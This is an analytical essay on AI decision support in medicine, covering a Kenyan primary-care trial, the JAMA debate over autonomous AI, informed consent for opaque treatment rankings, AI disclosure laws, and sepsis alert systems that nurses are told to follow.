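In the panel's opinion, these clinicians were poor at judging when to depart from the advice. Following it partly was not a safe choice either. The panel found 716 responses unjustified. Even if those included every case in which the clinician followed the advice fully (195) or not at all (232), the clinician must have followed it partly in at least 289 of them, which is half of all the cases of partly following it.

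The figures do not show that the AI was right in 92% of disagreements, because advice can be safe and appropriate without being better than the clinician's plan. Red alerts can also concern gaps in the notes, such as a missing blood pressure reading, and a clinician who follows part of the advice may have ordered only one of two tests. The panel knew only what was in the records, whereas the clinician had met the patient. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* adds that researchers still need to find out whether the results hold in richer countries, where the standard of care is already high.

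### The claim that doctors will make AI worse by correcting it

In August 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published an essay claiming that doctors who correct AI are likely to make care worse. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* argues that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. It also claims that once AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, AI alone is also better than the two working together. Medical Economics lists its authors as the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla.

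Two of the authors, Vinod Khosla and his son Neal, have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, reports that Vinod was an early investor in OpenAI and that Neal runs Curai Health, an online primary care company. Prasad, in *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs; Docs upset*, replies that most essays in *JAMA* come from people who profit from what they recommend, and grants that doctors could worsen outcomes by overriding AI. These interests are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they do not refute it.

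Emanuel told Southwick that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it are more likely to introduce errors than to find them. His arithmetic is sound. If the doctor is right 80% of the time, and we again assume two possible answers and independent errors, she will be right in only about one in 250 disagreements.

But a doctor and an AI together can do better than either alone. In the earlier example, the AI alone was right for 900 of 1,000 patients and the doctor alone for 800. A doctor who followed the AI except when she had extra information would be right for 935. Doctors who correct the AI make care worse only if they choose the wrong cases to correct. The panel's verdicts in Nairobi suggest that clinicians often do, which supports Emanuel. But those clinicians had less training than doctors, and the trial did not test the AI on its own.

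Current evidence also shows accuracy far below 99.9%. Brodeur and colleagues (*Science*, 2026) tested OpenAI's o1-preview on the records of 76 patients at a Boston emergency department. Working from the triage notes, the model reached the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for two attending doctors, according to Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?*. *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026) reports that the gap was widest at triage, when the least information was available, and that newer models have since replaced this one.

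When there are many possible diagnoses, the more accurate party can still be wrong in most disagreements. Suppose the model is right 67% of the time and the doctor 55%, and that they err independently and never give the same wrong answer. They will disagree in about 63% of cases. The model will be right in 48% of these, the doctor in 29%, and neither in the rest. The best response to a disagreement may therefore be to run another test, as Pozzi and colleagues suggest, rather than to choose whom to believe.

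Adam Rodman, a researcher on the Boston study, told Narang that its results do not mean that using the model would improve patients' care. The model worked from information clinicians had already gathered, whereas a doctor in the room can examine the patient and hear hesitation in their voice.

The *JAMA* essay relies heavily on simulated cases, and Southwick reports that the cardiologist Eric Topol called its claim unproven for that reason. Emanuel accepts that few of the studies took place in real clinics. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji points to the Kenyan trial, in which AI improved the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans but not the main outcome for patients. The trial's result is a fair warning against judging AI by how well it performs separate tasks, but it is a weaker reply to Emanuel, who could say that patients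 did not benefit because clinicians were free to ignore good advice.

Other critics say that the essay leaves out much of what doctors do. Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, agrees with the essay that AI will learn to turn a messy case into an accurate summary, but thinks it neglects what doctors offer beyond diagnosing and choosing treatment. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. Many people would not, but their preference does not show that doctors make fewer mistakes.

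The treatment threshold is a better reason to keep a person involved. Even with perfect risk estimates, the right threshold would depend on how much the patient with the lung clot fears another bleed. An AI could get that information from the patient directly, so this is a reason to include the patient's priorities, but it is a reason to include a doctor only if she is better at finding out what they are.

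### Doctors who lose the skill to disagree

Emanuel and his co-authors expect the gap between AI and doctors to widen, partly because doctors who rely on AI will lose their skills. If a doctor's accuracy falls from 80% to 70% while the AI's stays at 90%, she will be right in 21% of their disagreements instead of 31%. Deferring to the AI will then be more reasonable than before, but only because she lost skill by deferring so often.

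The evidence that this happens is still limited. Agweyu and colleagues cite an observational study of colonoscopy, which reported signs that endoscopists had become less skilled after exposure to AI. The study did not randomly assign endoscopists to use AI, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the result.

The earlier Nairobi study suggests the opposite. The share of visits in which the first signal was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, and stayed between 45% and 50% among those without it. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes before the AI pointed them out. However, the AI also judged whether they had made a mistake, and nobody tested them after taking the tool away. They may have become better clinicians, or just better at writing notes that did not trigger an alert.

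How a tool works may affect which of these happens. AI Consult comments after the clinician has written down her own decision, whereas a system that gives its answer first lets her skip making one. Lange hopes doctors will maintain their skills if they have to keep looking for reasons not to defer, but a doctor who is no longer sure of her own judgement may not recognise such a reason.

Even Emanuel thinks hospitals will need doctors who can work without AI, because power cuts and cyberattacks can take it offline. A hospital that counts on its doctors to overrule the AI when it is wrong needs them to have that ability every day. Such a hospital should have its doctors handle some cases without AI and track how often they are right.

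## Surgery recommended without reasons: consent and disclosure

When a patient's priorities should decide between two treatments, as they could for the lung clot, she needs enough information to choose. Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that an opaque system can leave her without it.

In their example, Mary has a poorly understood type of breast cancer. Her doctor uses a system that ranks treatments by how likely they are to succeed and is assumed to be more accurate than any human expert. It ranks removing both breasts well above chemotherapy and hormonal treatment, but Mary would much prefer hormonal treatment. The doctor can describe the side effects of each option, but neither he nor anyone else can tell her why the system ranked surgery first.

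Bjerring and Busch want doctors to treat patients as people with their own values and as equal partners in decisions. They think opaque systems are compatible with the first ideal, because Mary and her doctor can turn down a treatment that conflicts with her values. The second ideal is harder to meet, because partners have to share information and the doctor cannot share reasons he does not have. If Mary rejects surgery because she has misunderstood something, he cannot correct her by explaining the reasoning. Bjerring and Busch conclude that she cannot make a properly informed choice, however accurate the ranking is.

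Holm uses the same example to defend the Explanation View. He argues that validation may give the doctor good reason to think the system is right, but that shared decision-making also requires a rationale that doctor and patient can discuss. Yet the definition of shared decision-making he quotes requires only that they share the best available evidence and that the doctor help the patient consider her options and form informed preferences. A ranking without reasons could be the best available evidence, so whether Mary needs the reasons depends on what she could do with them.

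### Which facts depend on how the system works

| What Mary may want to know | Where the answer comes from | Does it depend on the system's inner workings? |
|---|---|---|
| Which treatments she could have | Guidelines and her doctor | No |
| What each involves, and its side effects | Studies of the treatments | No |
| Whether women do better if doctors follow the ranking | A trial | No |
| What the system counts as success | The developer | No, though the developer may keep it secret |
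| Whether the system knew about her earlier illness | The list of inputs | No |
| Whether that illness changed the ranking | Running the system again without it | No |
| Why surgery came first for her | An explanation of the output | Yes |

Mary can learn most of this without anyone understanding the system, if somebody has done the research. The trial is the hardest part of that research. A biopsy can show that a diagnosis was wrong, but each woman gets only one course of treatment, so nobody sees how she would have done on another. If surgeons had mostly operated on healthier women, surgery would look more effective in the records than it is, much as asthma looked protective in the pneumonia data. Bjerring and Busch avoid this difficulty by assuming that the system is right more often than experts.

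The reason for the ranking could still change Mary's decision. Suppose hormonal treatment scored badly because women with similar records often stopped taking the tablets. If Mary is sure she would take them, the low score is weak evidence about how well they would work for her, and she may be right to choose them. If it scored badly because her tumour does not respond to hormones, her determination makes no difference. She cannot learn which of these is true from the system's average accuracy. This supports the claim that a patient needs the reason when she may know or be able to change something it depends on, which is a narrower claim than Bjerring and Busch's.

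Like the critic of London's comparison with lithium, they say that a doctor who prescribes a poorly understood drug can still answer some of the patient's questions from its trials. An opaque system might rely on an unintelligible mixture of education, coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy. But a good trial of the system would also report who took part and how they fared, so this reply shows only that Mary's doctor needs such a trial. Gerdes, in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare*, likewise argues that rigorous validation can provide much of the explainability that patients and doctors need.

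Bjerring and Busch admit that their example is extreme, and some real tools for breast cancer are much easier to follow. The review *Artificial intelligence as treatment support in breast cancer* describes one that turns three sets of clinical guidelines into explicit rules. When specialists changed a treatment decision after using it, the new decision was better in 75% of cases. A patient can ask which guideline a recommendation came from, and her doctor can look it up.

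### What a ranking counts as best

Ranking treatments requires a standard for what makes one better than another. *Computer knows best?* (McDougall, 2019) examined Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that sorted cancer treatments into green, amber and red groups. The system ranked treatments by disease-free survival, so it placed those offering a longer life above those offering a more comfortable one, whatever the patient wanted.

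Suppose two women have the same cancer and the same prognosis. With surgery, 90% of women like them are alive after ten years, and with hormonal treatment 84% are. These numbers are invented. The first woman would accept almost anything for a better chance of survival, and thinks life after the operation would be 2% worse than life without it. The second has seen her sister go through the operation and thinks life after it would be 10% worse. If we count surviving with hormonal treatment as 1 and dying as 0, the options compare as follows:

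- For the first woman, surgery is worth 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.88, and hormonal treatment 0.84.
- For the second, surgery is worth 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, and hormonal treatment 0.84.

The first patient should have surgery and the second should not, although they agree on every medical fact. Nobody can measure feelings this precisely, but the comparison shows why a ranking by survival is wrong for the second patient even if its predictions are perfect. Explaining the predictions would not help her. She needs to know that the system ranked the options by survival and how much survival differs between them.

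McDougall argues that the patient's values should determine the AI's ranking of treatments, even if the doctor could bring them in afterwards, because a patient who can only react to a finished list has less influence. She also worries that people will take the list for the right answer and not notice the value judgement in it. She proposes "value-flexible" AI, which would rank treatments according to each patient's goals.

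Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, thinks the danger is small if the doctor knows which values are built into the system and discusses the options properly. He notes that textbooks contain values too. For example, recommending strict control of blood sugar means accepting a higher risk of dangerously low levels, which some patients would rather avoid. He is right that this problem is not unique to AI, but his condition is hard to meet because the doctor can know the system's values only if the developer discloses them. A simpler remedy is for the software to show survival, side effects and recovery time separately, so that the patient can rank them.

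It is hard to tell how much the values built into a ranking matter in practice. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a 2026 review, found 26 studies of Watson for Oncology, in which the system's recommendations matched those of specialist teams in 23% to 96% of cases. Agreement was generally lower for older patients and those with advanced cancer. Differing values may be part of the reason, since comfort and survival often conflict for these patients, but hospitals also lacked some of the recommended treatments.

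If the patient cannot speak for herself, relatives often have to say what she would want. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which relatives got this wrong in a third to a half of cases. The paper discusses software that would predict a patient's preferences from her own writing and history. Prince and colleagues would use it only for people who have lost the capacity to decide, so it would not replace asking Mary.

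### Should the doctor say that AI was involved?

Mary's doctor might owe her three things: to tell her that he used AI, to explain its output, and to offer her care without it. He can tell her that he used AI even if he cannot explain its output. But she cannot refuse AI she doesn't know about, so offering her care without it depends on telling her first.

Justia Verdict's *Is Informed Consent Necessary When Artificial Intelligence Is Used for Patient Care* (2024) argues that patients should know how and why doctors reach their recommendations, including whether an AI model contributed. DataEthics.eu's *Do patients need to know when AI is part of their treatment* adds that disclosure protects patients from harm and increases trust.

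Hatherley denies that doctors have a general duty to disclose their use of software that advises them. His argument does not cover systems that treat patients directly. He points out that doctors also draw on lectures, journals and memories of previous patients, and nobody expects them to list all of these. He argues that if a system is too risky, the hospital should restrict it or stop using it. Asking patients to accept the risk moves responsibility away from the people who can reduce it, and a hospital could later use the disclosure as an excuse. In *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) similarly want bioethics to separate respect for autonomy from the duties of beneficence and justice.

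Hatherley is right that consent cannot make a bad system acceptable. But he treats each risk as either too small to mention or something to fix before anyone uses the system, and many risks are neither. Hospitals work hard to prevent infections after surgery, and surgeons still warn patients about the remaining risk.

Hatherley gives a similar answer on bias. *Race in the Machine*, a law review article, argues for changing the consent process so that people of colour learn when doctors use technology that probably reflects the unequal care these patients have received. He calls it a double standard to require this when doctors do not disclose their own prejudices. That is a fair reply to a vague warning that AI may be biased, but it does not cover a measured difference. If tests show that a system misses twice as many cancers in Black women, a Black patient has a specific reason to want another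 opinion, and her doctor should tell her.

The comparison with lectures and journals also works only when the AI is one influence among many. Mary's doctor has no reason to prefer surgery except the AI's recommendation. If he says only "I recommend surgery", she will assume that he has a medical reason he could explain. Hatherley would answer that the doctor should not have relied so heavily on the system. That may be right, but Mary should still know that he did.

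Sometimes no doctor considers the output. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis in parts of Tanzania that have no radiologists. According to the paper, patients do not learn that software classified their X-ray or how often it is wrong, and they have no formal way to ask a person to check. The paper's evidence from Zambia is weaker, since it mainly shows that the published studies do not discuss what patients knew. But the case for disclosure is strong wherever no person reviews the software's result. A patient who has been coughing for weeks and gets a negative result should know that nobody has looked at the image, so that she comes back if the cough continues.

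### What the law counts as material

Lawyers call information "material" if it matters enough to a patient's decision that the doctor must disclose it. The leading UK case is *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2015. Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, so she had a 9% to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not mention this risk, because she thought serious harm was unlikely and that women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

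The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material in either of two situations:

- A reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it.
- The doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would.

Under this test, Mary's doctor clearly has to discuss the risks of surgery, as well as hormonal treatment if it is a reasonable alternative. The test does not directly address whether he must mention the software, because it concerns risks and alternatives, not the sources of a doctor's opinion. The second part of the test helps answer that question if Mary has asked how he reached his recommendation or has said that she distrusts computers.

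In the later case of *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the Supreme Court left it to the doctor's professional judgement which alternatives are reasonable. If the doctor decides that hormonal treatment isn't a reasonable option because the software ranked it low, Mary may never hear about it. That is a good reason for doctors to list the options before they look at the software's output.

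*Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020) considers a doctor who recommends removing a man's prostate without saying that the advice came from AI. Some US courts ask what a reasonable doctor would disclose, and others ask what a reasonable patient would want to know. Cohen concluded that the doctor would probably not be liable under either standard. Courts have ruled against surgeons who let someone else operate without the patient's agreement. An AI that makes the decision is a little like such a substitute, but those cases mostly concern who carries out a treatment rather than who decided on it.

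Cohen thought a claim more plausible if the system is opaque, has an outsized role in the decision, or is used to cut costs, or if the patient asks about it. Mary's case meets the first two conditions. He also considered requiring disclosure only when a system lacks some sign of reliability, such as a regulator's review. But a review does not guarantee good evidence, because most AI devices reach the US market without a new trial. In 2024, Justia Verdict still described the question as untested in court. *Artificial Intelligence and the Law of Informed Consent* (Cohen and Slottje, 2024) proposed an approach based on shared decision-making.

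Hatherley discusses an argument by Findley and colleagues that information is probably material if it would change many patients' decisions, which surveys might show. He replies that in a homophobic society this would oblige gay doctors to disclose their sexuality. He adds that a reasonable patient would not be put off by AI, because aversion to algorithms is irrational. The first reply is convincing, but the second goes too far. A woman can hesitate to have both breasts removed on the basis of an unexplained ranking without being prejudiced against algorithms.

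### What the doctor has to explain

Hatherley observes that disclosure does not make an opaque output clearer. A doctor who admits to using the system still cannot give any reason beyond "the AI told me so." But if he discloses it, Mary can ask for a second opinion or ask what he would have recommended without the system.

Amann and colleagues think patients should learn about the core principles and risks of a system, as they do before a scan. They say a doctor should at least be able to explain what information the system takes in, what it produces, and how it learned from examples. The doctor could explain all this about a black box, but Mary would still not learn why surgery is right for *her*.

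Asking Mary's doctor to explain his recommendation is more useful than asking him to explain the software. If he can justify surgery from the size of her tumour, her family history and trial results, she has the reasons she needs, whether or not the system used them. If he cannot, he should tell her that the system ranked surgery first and give her the evidence for trusting the system, rather than present surgery as his own medical conclusion.

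In a 2020 paper on "contestable" AI, Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm (not the Sune Holm who defends the Explanation View) base their account of explanation on what a patient needs to contest a diagnosis. They list how the system uses her data, its possible biases, how well it performs, and how work is divided between it and the staff. Nobody has to trace the path from input to output to provide this information. With it, Mary could object, for example, that the system was given an old scan or that nobody had tested it on women of her age.

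### Can a patient insist on care without AI?

Ploug and Holm also defend a right to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. Hatherley distinguishes a weak version, which covers only decisions that AI makes alone, from a strong version, which covers any AI involvement. Ploug and Holm base the strong version on a right to act on rational concerns about the future. A patient might fear that a few companies will monopolise diagnosis or that AI will come to control important institutions.

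Hatherley objects that if rational concerns about AI gave patients a right to refuse it, similar concerns would justify refusing almost anything. People have had rational concerns about managed care, in which insurers control costs by limiting treatment, but that does not give each patient a right to opt out. Hospitals would also have to keep separate services without AI as it becomes part of X-ray, MRI and ECG machines, which could take money from other patients. Ploug and Holm suggest that in such cases a patient could demand less AI instead of none. Hatherley thinks this concession severely weakens the basis for the right.

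The consequences of refusing AI vary so much that a single rule seems unwise. Mary's doctor can ignore the ranking and ask colleagues what they would do, which takes an hour or two. A woman in the Swedish screening trial who refused AI would have needed a second radiologist, which is easy to arrange only while the programme employs enough of them. In a Tanzanian clinic without a radiologist, refusing may mean that nobody reads the image. A hospital should respect a refusal where it can easily do so, and otherwise tell the patient what refusing would mean for her care.

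None of this affects the right to refuse the operation. A competent adult can turn down surgery for any reason, including that nobody can explain why it was recommended. Mary would have no duty to follow the system even if the doctor did.

### What patients and citizens say they want

In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer and colleagues (2021) asked two citizens' juries in England to weigh accuracy against explanation. Each jury had 18 members of the public, who heard evidence and deliberated for five days. The jurors favoured accuracy when AI diagnosed strokes or matched kidneys to recipients, but they valued explanations at least as highly as accuracy in recruitment and criminal justice.

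This supports the Validation View for strokes and kidneys, but neither case resembles Mary's. A patient with a suspected stroke wants the correct diagnosis quickly, and her values hardly affect which diagnosis is correct. The juries did not consider a patient choosing between treatments that would change her life in different ways.

People also want to know when AI is involved. In a survey of about 2,000 US adults by Platt and colleagues (2024), *Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, more than 60% felt strongly that they should be notified. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of US adults said they would be uncomfortable if their own provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatments. Hatherley had argued that there was no evidence of aversion to doctors who use algorithms, as opposed to the algorithms themselves. Pew's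 result is some evidence of it, although patients who report discomfort in a survey might still accept treatment.

A patient can want the most accurate system available and still want to know that her doctor is using it. Cynthia Chauhan, in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Dr. AI Will See You Now*, describes herself as "not anti AI" but cautious, and wants patients to share in deciding whether to use it.

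### Disclosure laws in California, Texas and the EU

Some legislatures have passed laws without waiting for the courts, but these laws cover very different situations. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a clinic or hospital uses generative AI to write messages to patients about their health. The clinic or hospital must disclose in the message that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. This isn't required if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. The law would not require Mary's doctor to tell her anything, because the ranking went to him and he spoke to her himself.

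Texas comes much closer to a general duty. SB 1188, in effect since September 2025, requires practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommendations about treatment based on a patient's record. Since January 2026, HB 149 has also required disclosure of AI in healthcare, normally no later than the day treatment begins. In Texas, Mary would learn about the software, but neither law requires her doctor to explain why it ranked surgery first.

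The EU's AI Act requires that staff can override high-risk systems. It also gives patients two rights that could matter here. Organisations that use certain high-risk systems to make or assist decisions about people must tell those people they are doing so. Anyone significantly harmed by such a decision can also demand a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

Both rights, however, apply only to uses on one list in the Act, such as emergency triage and decisions about who is eligible for public healthcare services. Software that recommends cancer treatment is normally high-risk because it is a medical device, not because it is on that list, so Mary would probably have neither right under the Act.

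The duties also do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The right to an explanation depends on the same list, so patients are unlikely to benefit from it much before the end of 2027. Until then, a European patient who wants to know whether AI influenced her doctor's advice has to ask or rely mainly on national consent law.

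## Sepsis alerts and nurses who are told to act on them

Mary's doctor could ignore the software's ranking without asking anyone. Many nurses have less freedom because their hospital has a protocol, a fixed series of steps that staff start when the software raises an alert. Hospitals often use such alerts for sepsis, a reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill.

### A blood test that the nurse thought unnecessary

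In June 2023, Lisa Bannon reported in the *Wall Street Journal* on Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento who had received an alert that one of her patients had sepsis. PJ Media's *Do you trust AI with your health care* (2023) quotes Beebe as saying she had worked with cancer patients for 15 years, and she was sure the alert was wrong. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, she thought the software had not accounted for the patient's leukaemia.

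The alert gave no reasons. According to Beebe, hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol, which meant drawing blood. She needed a doctor's approval to override the alert, and she could face discipline if she was wrong. "I can't know why. I just have to do it," she told the *Journal*. She drew the blood, and the test was negative. The draw had exposed the patient to a small risk of infection and would add to the patient's bill.

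UC Davis described the rules differently. It said it recommends the steps after an alert but does not require them, and that a nurse who thinks they make no sense for her patient should use her judgement and contact the doctor. It disciplines nurses for overriding an alert only if the decision is "blatantly against standards of care".

The hospital described acting on the alert as a default, while Beebe described it as a requirement. Both may have been sincere, since a nurse can treat a recommendation as an order if she has to find a doctor before departing from it and fears the consequences of a mistake. Her decision to draw the blood depends on what she believes the rules are, so being free to decline doesn't help the patient if she doesn't know she can.

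The negative test shows that Beebe was right about this patient, but the protocol may still be sound, because even a sensible protocol will lead to many negative tests.

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case in which following an alert could have harmed the patient. Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when the software flagged an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys could not remove the extra fluid, which might have ended up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, but he refused.

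A doctor overheard them and stepped in. In Scientific American's account, the doctor ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid. In Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, the doctor ordered a slow infusion instead. In both accounts, the woman did not get the large, fast dose.

Hart objected to the standard treatment for sepsis because it could have harmed the woman even if the alert was right. A more accurate alert would have helped with Beebe's doubt, which was about the diagnosis, but not with Hart's.

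### What happened when outsiders tested Epic's model

Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a sepsis model in 2018. It was a form of logistic regression, the readable method the Pittsburgh team had chosen for pneumonia, but Epic kept the model proprietary. Hundreds of hospitals installed it.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays, about 7% of which involved sepsis. The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct) of 12%. In every 1,000 stays, then, the model flagged about 22 of the 66 patients with sepsis, missed the other 44, and flagged about 160 patients who did not have sepsis.

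The Michigan team also found that the alerts might have helped only 183 patients, those who were flagged and had sepsis but had not received prompt antibiotics from their doctors. The model flagged 6,971 hospital stays in all, or 38 for each of those patients.

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model's success rate fell from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. These percentages appear to be AUCs, on which guessing scores 50%. The first version of the model also used antibiotics as an input, but a doctor who has ordered antibiotics already suspects an infection, so she learns nothing new from an alert based on her order. Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

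Epic replies that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes with its model, and that a second version performs better. The second claim now has independent support from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model would flag 60% of patients with sepsis. At that setting, 13% to 26% of the new version's alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. When the new version was right, it typically warned clinicians 1.4 to 7.1 hours before they first ordered antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test, so its alerts often gave them new information.

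Still, at least three in four flagged patients did not have sepsis. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and only 2% to 4% of the scores above the threshold came within four hours before sepsis. A nurse whose hospital does not silence repeat alerts would therefore see far more false alarms than the 13% to 26% figure suggests. Wong and colleagues also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a completed blood count, because the developer advises ignoring early scores for such patients. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

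To flag 60% of patients with sepsis, the University of Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. If Michigan copied Emory's protocol, including its threshold, it would miss a larger share of its sepsis patients than Emory does. Hospitals also use different versions of the model. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations used the new version and more than 100 still used the old one.

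### Two systems with better evidence

Johns Hopkins developed a system called TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System) with advice from nurses and intensive-care doctors. In a 2022 study of more than 590,000 patient visits, the death rate among sepsis patients whom TREWS had flagged was 3.3 percentage points lower if clinicians acted on the alert within three hours. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis* cites a companion study in which such patients got antibiotics 1.85 hours sooner. In that study, clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated.

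*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the TREWS study a trial, but the researchers did not assign anyone at random. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* correctly describes it as a cohort study, which compared patients whose alerts got a quick response with patients whose alerts did not. The two groups may have differed in other ways. For example, doctors may respond quickly when the signs are obvious, and slowly when a patient has several illnesses and is more likely to die whatever the doctors do. The researchers adjusted only for the differences they could measure.

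The study also provides weak support for obeying alerts. The patients who did better were those whose alerts a clinician had reviewed and agreed with. Clinicians rejected most of the alerts they evaluated, so requiring them to treat every flagged patient would have been a different intervention, with unknown results.

UC San Diego uses a deep-learning system, COMPOSER, that tracks more than 150 facts about each emergency patient. Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024) explains that the system alerts a nurse, who can pass the alert on to a doctor. Ya Libnan's *When every minute matters* (2026) reports that in a study of 6,217 patients with sepsis, the death rate was 1.9 percentage points lower after the hospital introduced COMPOSER. Since this was a before-and-after comparison, other changes in care could explain part of the drop.

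| System | Share of sepsis patients flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic, version 1 (Michigan, 2021) | 33% | 12% | Not measured |
| Epic, version 2 (four health systems, 2026) | 60%, set by the researchers | 13% to 26% | Not measured |
| TREWS (2022) | 82% | 38% of evaluated alerts, in the clinicians' opinion | 3.3 points lower after a quick response |
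| COMPOSER (UC San Diego) | – | – | 1.9 points lower than before |

### The same protocol with different software

Suppose a hospital orders its nurses to draw blood from every patient the software flags. The treatment threshold from the lung clot case shows how accurate the alerts have to be. If 12% are correct, the test is worthwhile when the benefit of catching a case of sepsis is more than about seven times (88/12) the harm of an unnecessary test. If 26% are correct, the benefit has to be more than about three times the harm. Early treatment can save a life and a blood test rarely does much damage, so the order seems reasonable with either version of Epic's model.

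But this calculation assumes that the staff would otherwise have missed the sepsis, and with Epic's first version they usually would have recognised it anyway. If each alert takes a nurse 20 minutes, 38 alerts take nearly 13 hours, and judging by the Michigan figures, only one of them would concern a patient whose doctors had missed the sepsis or treated it late. The nurse could probably have done more good by spending those hours with her other patients. Alerts from the second version often arrive before anyone suspects sepsis, so ordering nurses to act on them is easier to defend.

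An order to give fluids immediately needs much better evidence, because fluids can seriously harm some patients. None of the studies supports giving fluids to every flagged patient without an examination. A hospital that replaces its software should therefore review its protocol too, and even a hospital with good software should ask which steps an alert alone can justify.

### The case for binding the nurse

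*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research in which each hour's delay in treating sepsis raised mortality by 4%. A protocol lets a nurse start treatment at once, without first persuading a busy doctor, which especially helps a junior nurse at night. In a randomised trial in Thailand, 68% of patients with sepsis got antibiotics within an hour when the emergency department had a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% without one. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used alerts. Both results concern having an alert and do not show that staff should be unable to overrule it.

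A protocol also makes care more consistent. Without one, a patient's treatment may depend on which nurse is on duty, or on whether she takes the patient's complaints seriously. Individual judgement can also be poor. In the Nairobi trial, a panel thought most of the clinicians' responses to red alerts were unjustified. Beebe said she knows a septic patient when she sees one, but an experienced nurse can be wrong even when she feels that certain.

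An example with some invented figures illustrates the possible harm of letting a nurse override alerts. Suppose 20 of every 100 alerts are correct. A skilled nurse who may refuse to draw blood rightly dismisses 60 of the 80 false alerts but wrongly dismisses two of the 20 correct ones, delaying those two patients' treatment by six hours. About 10% of the sepsis patients in the study by Wong and colleagues died in hospital. If each hour of delay raises that risk by a relative 4%, a six-hour delay would raise it to roughly 12.4%. For every 2,000 alerts, letting nurses override would then cause about one extra death and avoid 1,200 blood tests.

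A hospital could reasonably prefer the tests, even though this nurse is right in 60 of the 62 cases where she overrides the alert. The tests are harder to justify if they take nurses away from other sick patients. Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse in California, told Scientific American that about half of the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false, and that staff must leave patients already known to be at high risk to check each alert.

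### What the nurse knows and what she answers for

The best argument against a binding protocol is that the nurse has information the software lacks. Hart, for example, could see the catheter. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies health algorithms at Berkeley, points out that the models mostly analyse electronic records, which do not show how a patient walks or answers questions.

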